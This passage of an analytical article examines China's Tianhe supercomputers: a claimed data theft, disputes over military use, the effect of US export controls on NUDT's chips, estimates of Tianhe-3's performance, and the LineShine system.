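Nobody has confirmed the claimed theft of 10 petabytes. The samples that NetAskari examined amount to less than a millionth of that and could have come from a much smaller theft. The seller told the blog that the copying took six months. To copy 10 petabytes in that time, data would have had to leave the centre at about 5 gigabits a second, day and night, and NetAskari thought somebody would probably have noticed.

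PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) reported other reasons for doubt. Vx-underground, a well-known archive of malicious software, had never heard of FlamingChina and estimated that storing so much data would cost at least $43,000 a month.

The asking price also looks suspicious, though part of the problem seems to be an arithmetic error. SpyCloud reports a price of 10 Monero, a cryptocurrency, for the full set and converts this to about $320. One Monero was worth hundreds of dollars at the time, so ten would have cost thousands. That is close to the $3,000 that NetAskari says the seller first charged just to see a list of the files. Yee later reported a price of hundreds of thousands of dollars for the full set. SpyCloud may have mistaken the fee for the list for the price of the data, but the seller may also have changed the terms.

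Later reporting has not settled the question. In March, NetAskari saw screenshots of a storage system holding roughly the claimed amount of data and spoke to someone who claimed to be the thief. In *NSCC hack*, NetAskari judged the story more likely real than fake, but had received no new files and did not consider the screenshots "irrefutable proof".

No official confirmation or denial had surfaced by early December 2026. Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach* (2026), a post on an aviation blog, found no warning on the centre's public notices page in April, but the newest notice on the page dated from June 2023, so the centre's silence is weak evidence against a breach.

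### Where the two sides disagree

Few people on either side would rule out past military use of the Tianjin centre, but they disagree about how much it matters. To US export officials, even a little military use matters, because a chip sold for drug research can run weapons software the same day and the seller cannot check. Defenders judge the centres by all their users, and argue that a shared centre is no more a military base than a civilian airport where air force planes sometimes land.

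The two sides are answering different questions. The American argument is a reasonable basis for requiring a licence, but it does not show that the centres are part of the PLA. Showing that the centres are mainly military would require knowing how much computing time military users receive and whether those users can take priority over others.

NUDT's role in the centres can also be read in two ways. It designed the machines and has a seat on the Tianjin centre's council, so it could probably get computing time if it asked. But this influence falls short of control. Sun Yat-sen University took over management of the Guangzhou centre seven months after the US listing, and no published document gives NUDT a reserved share of any machine or a right to inspect other users' work.

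NUDT may not need the centres for its most sensitive work, since it can run machines in Changsha, as it did with Tianhe-2 before the move south. A military expert quoted in Chen and Liu's *US sanctions against Chinese supercomputer centres may have limited impact, observers say* saw no immediate problem for weapons development from the new listings in 2021, which would make sense if the weapons designers had other computers.

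The bunker-buster file does not confirm the nuclear claim. It concerns a conventional bomb, although the mathematics of shock waves and breaking metal is useful for both kinds of weapon. The file also dates from ten years after the US accusation, when the Tianjin centre had already added a Tianhe-3 prototype, so it does not show what Tianhe-1A was used for in 2015. Tianhe-2 was in Guangzhou, so the file is not evidence about that machine either.

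If the file is genuine, it removes one objection to the nuclear claim, that a centre with so many civilian customers would never take on weapons work. But nuclear weapon designs are among any state's most closely guarded secrets, and a computer that thousands of outsiders use would still be an odd place to keep them. Weapons scientists could, however, have used the centres for less secret parts of their work, such as studying how materials behave under pressure. The US definition would cover that research if it was for a nuclear device, but Commerce has never said whether this is what it meant.

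## Whether US export controls held the Tianhe line back

Some say the American export controls delayed NUDT by years and cost it money, while others say they pushed NUDT to replace American chips with its own, which the US could not withhold. Both views are partly right. The Tianhe-2 upgrade came about two and a half years late, and NUDT's own accelerators supplied most of the upgraded machine's speed. The effect after 2018 is harder to judge because China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500.

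### The refusal of Intel's licence

In July 2014 the Guangzhou centre's director, Yuan Xuefeng, announced an upgrade of Tianhe-2 from 54 to more than 100 petaflop/s, with new hardware to follow in 2015, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *World's Fastest Supercomputer Gets even Faster* (2014). A month later the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain supercomputer projects at Inspur, which had delivered Tianhe-2's nodes. Intel applied for the licence, but the department refused it.

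Intel's statement in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015) describes these events but doesn't date the refusal, which must have come between August 2014 and 9 April 2015, when Intel confirmed it. Commerce had therefore begun to block the upgrade six months before it put NUDT and the three centres on the Entity List in February 2015.

Accounts differ on which chips NUDT wanted. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* describes a plan to double Tianhe-2 to 110 petaflop/s with more of the same parts. The Next Platform reports that NUDT wanted Knights Landing, a newer Xeon Phi, to add 45 petaflop/s. The TOP500 article claims that Intel had sold its chips for Tianhe-2 at a discount of nearly 70%. It names no source, but if the claim is true, NUDT lost an unusually cheap supplier.

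The Register expected the ban to slow China slightly and then speed up its chip industry. It also cited Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, who had recently written that he opposed earlier limits on chip exports while running the agency. He had come to think a healthy American computer industry mattered more than a lead in computing speed over any one country.

### The Matrix-2000 and Tianhe-2A

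Lu Yutong, then a professor at NUDT, presented the Matrix-2000, the replacement for Intel's accelerator, at a conference in Frankfurt in July 2015. It is a digital signal processor, a kind of chip common in radar and remote sensing, adapted for scientific arithmetic. Its 128 cores each do 16 operations per clock cycle at 1.2 billion cycles a second, which works out to 2.46 teraflop/s, more than twice the speed of the Xeon Phi it replaced.

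HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) published details from a report by Jack Dongarra, who had attended a conference in Guangzhou that September. Each node of Tianhe-2A kept its two Intel Xeons and received two Matrix-2000 accelerators, for a peak of 5.34 teraflop/s. The planned 17,792 nodes would therefore reach 95 petaflop/s, the total Dongarra gave. The Next Platform's figure of four accelerators per node would imply 182 petaflop/s. NUDT later enlarged the machine slightly, and The Next Platform now puts it at 61.4 petaflop/s on Linpack, out of a peak of 100.7.

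The completion date slipped three times:

| Date of the plan | Accelerator | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | Intel Xeon Phi | End of 2015 |
| July 2015 | Matrix-2000 | 2016 |
| September 2017, with a quarter of the work done | Matrix-2000 | November 2017 |

Tianhe-2A entered the TOP500 in fourth place in June 2018. The US export controls may not have caused the whole delay, since an upgrade with Intel chips could have been late too.

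The delay probably didn't shorten Tianhe's time at the top of the ranking. Tianhe-2 kept first place without the upgrade until Sunway TaihuLight overtook it, and TaihuLight would have beaten the upgraded machine too. Users lost more, because they had to wait for almost twice the computing power. They also lost the convenience of Intel chips with similar instruction sets in each node. NUDT had to write new compilers and system software for the Matrix-2000.

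Tianhe-2A still depended on Intel for its general-purpose processors. It had more nodes than Tianhe-2 and so needed about 3,600 more Xeons. NUDT has not explained where the additional chips came from, but they may have been spares or earlier purchases. The Xeons supplied only 8% of the machine's peak performance, so most of its arithmetic no longer relied on American chips.

### Whether the controls created NUDT's chips

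The export controls more likely gave NUDT's existing accelerator work a large and urgent use than started it. Dongarra wrote that NUDT took about two years after the embargo to design and build its replacement, the Matrix-2000, and called the result impressive. That would make the chip a product of the controls, but Lu Yutong presented its design only five months after the Entity List decision. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* inferred that NUDT must have been working on it for some time, possibly for military systems. NUDT had also tested an accelerator of its own, the FT-64, in 2006.

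TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* goes further and calls TaihuLight the most visible result of the Chinese chip-making that the ban accelerated. This is unconvincing because TaihuLight, which has more than ten million cores, was running 16 months after the 2015 listing, so its design must have been well advanced when the listing was made. Its designers were also not among the four bodies that Commerce listed.

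### The 2021 listings and Phytium

In April 2021 Commerce added seven more Chinese supercomputing bodies to the Entity List: the national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, two companies associated with Shenwei processors, and Phytium, a chip designer based in Tianjin. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security accused them of buying American goods for work that supports China's military, its military modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The Bureau set a presumption of denial for all seven, which was stricter than the case-by-case review it had promised for NUDT in 2015.

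Phytium matters most to Tianhe because its FT-2000+ processor was in the Tianhe-3 prototype. The "FT" in the names of NUDT's older processors also stands for Feiteng, the company's Chinese name. According to business records cited by the University of Colorado (2021), the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, the Tianjin centre and the Tianjin city government founded Phytium in August 2014. The same article calls the Tianjin centre a lab run by NUDT, which overstates the university's role there. NUDT is linked to Phytium through its seat on the centre's council, but these records do not show that NUDT is a shareholder.

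*Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, an archived trade-press article, attributes Phytium's rise to the loss of the Xeon Phi. The dates don't fit well. Three state bodies set up Phytium as a joint venture in the same month that Commerce first told Intel to apply for a licence, and they are unlikely to have arranged it that quickly. Phytium's chips are also general-purpose processors, so they could not simply replace an accelerator like the Xeon Phi.

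The 2021 listing exposed a weakness in China's "domestic" chips. Phytium designed its processors in China, but the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC manufactured them. The listing did not oblige TSMC to stop. Caixin Global's *US Adds 7 Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Export Ban List* (2021) explained that Commerce had not applied the additional rule it used to restrict Huawei's access to foreign factories.

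South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* reported that TSMC suspended new orders from Phytium anyway, so Phytium had to rely on its stock of 7-nanometre chips, which Chinese factories could not yet make in bulk. The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* attributes the decision to politics, saying TSMC did not want to be seen making chips that might help design weapons for use against Taiwan. Alchip, a Taiwanese company that did design work for Phytium, also halted production for it, although Phytium had provided 39% of Alchip's revenue in 2020, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

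It is less clear whether NUDT's own accelerators had the same weakness. Dongarra told HPCwire about the Matrix-2000, "They claim it was fabbed in China," and added that NUDT did not want the manufacturing process disclosed.

### The MT-3000

NUDT's next chip, the MT-3000, combines the processor and the accelerator. Its 16 general-purpose cores run Linux. The rest of the chip has 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores, divided equally among four clusters. Each control core directs 16 accelerator cores.

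The memory has several levels, and programmers must plan how data moves between them. Each control core has 64 kilobytes of memory, and its 16 accelerator cores share another 768 kilobytes. Each cluster has a 6-megabyte shared store, 48 megabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 32 gigabytes of DDR4 memory. A cluster cannot read another cluster's memory, so the general-purpose cores have to manage transfers between clusters.

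NUDT gives the chip's speed as 11.6 teraflop/s. The Next Platform takes this to be a Linpack result and calculates a peak of 12.87, but 11.6 appears to be the peak already, because NUDT describes the peak of its 1,024-chip prototype as nearly 12 petaflop/s. That many chips would total 11.88 petaflop/s at 11.6 teraflop/s each, and 13.2 petaflop/s at 12.87.

The Next Platform suspects that SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, makes the MT-3000, perhaps with a 14-nanometre process, but NUDT has not confirmed it. *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) argues that China's first exascale machines were hot, large and presumably expensive because of their older manufacturing processes. This supports the view that the controls raised costs, although no published budget shows by how much.

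### How fast Tianhe-3 is

Tianhe-3, the large machine NUDT built from these chips, has never appeared on the TOP500, so its speed is known only from estimates. The Next Platform took rumoured speeds of 2.05 exaflop/s peak and 1.57 sustained and calculated how many chips they would require. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of ageing steel in nuclear reactors, describes a smaller machine with a peak of 1.6 exaflop/s and more than 110,000 nodes, each built around one MT-3000.

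Dividing each peak by the speed of a chip shows how many nodes it requires:

| Estimate | Peak, exaflop/s | Chip speed, teraflop/s | Nodes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Platform | 2.05 | 12.87 | 159,000 |
| The same peak with NUDT's chip speed | 2.05 | 11.6 | 177,000 |
| Han and colleagues | 1.6 | 11.5 | 139,000 |

Han and colleagues' figures do not quite agree, since 110,000 nodes at 11.5 teraflop/s each would reach only 1.27 exaflop/s, not 1.6. Either the machine has far more than 110,000 nodes, or its chips run faster than reported. With 110,000 nodes, each chip would need to reach about 14.5 teraflop/s.

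Even the lowest combination puts the theoretical peak above one exaflop/s. Sustained speed is less certain. NUDT projected that a 100-cabinet MT-3000 system would reach about 75% of its peak on Linpack, and 75% of 1.27 exaflop/s is about 0.95 exaflop/s. The steel simulation does not show whether Tianhe-3 can sustain an exaflop/s, because its largest run on the machine used 8,192 nodes, with a combined peak of about 94 petaflop/s.

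Morgan reports that an earlier stage of Tianhe-3, with older accelerators, reached 1.3 exaflop/s out of a peak of 1.7 in late 2021. Han and colleagues give a peak closer to 1.7 than to the later figure of 2.05, but they do not explain where they got it.

### Tianjin, Guangzhou and Tianhe Xingyi

The Guangzhou centre unveiled a machine called Tianhe Xingyi on 6 December 2023, and many people have assumed it is Tianhe-3. The Next Platform first presented the link to the MT-3000 processor as its own extrapolation and later treated Xingyi as Tianhe-3's probable nickname. *Tianhe-3*, a page in an online supercomputing reference, also places a single machine in Guangzhou, but it cites The Next Platform for the processor, so it is not independent support.

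The evidence for Tianjin is more direct. In 2022 China Daily described Meng Xiangfei and his colleagues as building the Tianhe-3 prototype at the Tianjin centre, and Asia Times also places Tianhe-3 there. The Next Platform itself quotes a 2023 procurement notice from a buyer seeking 360,000 node-hours on MT-3000 chips for wind calculations. The buyer chose Tianjin without competition because no other centre offered the chips.

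The Chinese launch reports also suggest that Xingyi is a different machine from Tianhe-3. Xinhua's report mentions multicore processors but not accelerators or Tianhe-3. It describes Xingyi's general-purpose CPU power, network and storage as double, or at least a large multiple of, Tianhe-2's. Some English-language reports described this as a doubling of total speed, which would be about 200 petaflop/s. But Tianhe-2A's Xeons supply only 7.5 petaflop/s, so doubling the CPU power could mean as little as 15 petaflop/s. Data Center Dynamics' *China unveils Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer* also treats Xingyi and Tianhe-3 as separate machines.

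Tianhe-3 is therefore probably in Tianjin, and Xingyi is probably a separate system. But the procurement notice predates Xingyi's launch and mentions an exascale "verification system" at Tianjin, which may be only the prototype. Han and colleagues do not give the location of the machine they used. The Guangzhou centre upgraded Xingyi in 2025 without publishing technical details, so it may now contain MT-3000s as well.

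### What limits the MT-3000 for AI

Lu, Luan and colleagues (2026) at Beihang University in Beijing tested how well the MT-3000 runs large language models. In *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers*, they found that the main obstacle is how slowly data reaches the chip from memory. They measured about 120 gigabytes a second, compared with 1,935 for Nvidia's A800, a graphics chip used for AI.

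Memory bandwidth matters because a language model generates one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and the chip must read nearly all of the model's weights for each one. A model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. One MT-3000 would need almost an eighth of a second to read them, so it could generate at most eight or nine tokens a second for a single user, compared with about 138 for an A800.

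Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can use each weight for several requests before reading the next. The team also wrote the most important routines by hand in assembly language and combined steps to access memory less often. On three chips, these changes raised the 7-billion-weight model's speed from 1 to 321 tokens a second.

The team then compared ten MT-3000s with one A800. With short prompts, the MT-3000s generated 975 tokens a second on the smallest model, compared with the A800's 584, but were 13% slower than the A800 on a model with 13 billion weights. The ten chips had about twice the A800's peak arithmetic speed. They were supposed to match it, but the team counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation, while Nvidia counts them as two.

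Lu and colleagues also report that a 70-billion-weight model ran on the MT-3000s but not on the A800. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes and the A800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a second graphics card might have solved the problem. The tests covered only running finished models, and training makes other demands. The tests show that a Tianhe machine can serve language models if programmers put in a lot of work, but that it needs many chips to match one A800.

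### LineShine

China regained first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine at the national centre in Shenzhen that is not part of the Tianhe line. It reached 2.198 exaflop/s and was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no other big system. LineShine has no separate accelerators, and its LX2 processors have 304 cores each and up to 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, more than 30 times what the Beihang team measured on the MT-3000.

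Dongarra (2026) writes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that the Shenzhen centre and the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center designed and built LineShine with partners he does not name. Morgan attributes the LX2 to the Shenzhen centre and Huawei. Neither mentions a role for NUDT. LineShine's operating system, Kylin, and its chief designer, Lu Yutong, both originally came from NUDT. NUDT could be among the unnamed partners, but there is no evidence that it is.

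LineShine is strong evidence that the controls did not keep China from building a record-breaking machine. The Shenzhen centre, which the 2021 rule also lists as "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", had been on the Entity List for two years when development began in 2023. But LineShine does about 15% less arithmetic per watt than El Capitan, the American computer it displaced, and Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that it came fourth on a test that resembles AI work, at less than half El Capitan's speed.

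LineShine's success is much weaker evidence about Tianhe. It does not confirm any of the estimates for Tianhe-3, which uses a different chip. It also does not show that NUDT can get enough of its own chips made, since nobody has confirmed which factory makes either the LX2 or the MT-3000.

The controls may also have made Tianhe harder to measure. According to Tom's Hardware, China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500 in about 2021, after the United States had put several Chinese supercomputing organisations under export controls. Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they were not allowed to submit results, which he understood as a way to avoid American attention. The Shenzhen centre has now published its score, but NUDT has not published one for Tianhe-3.
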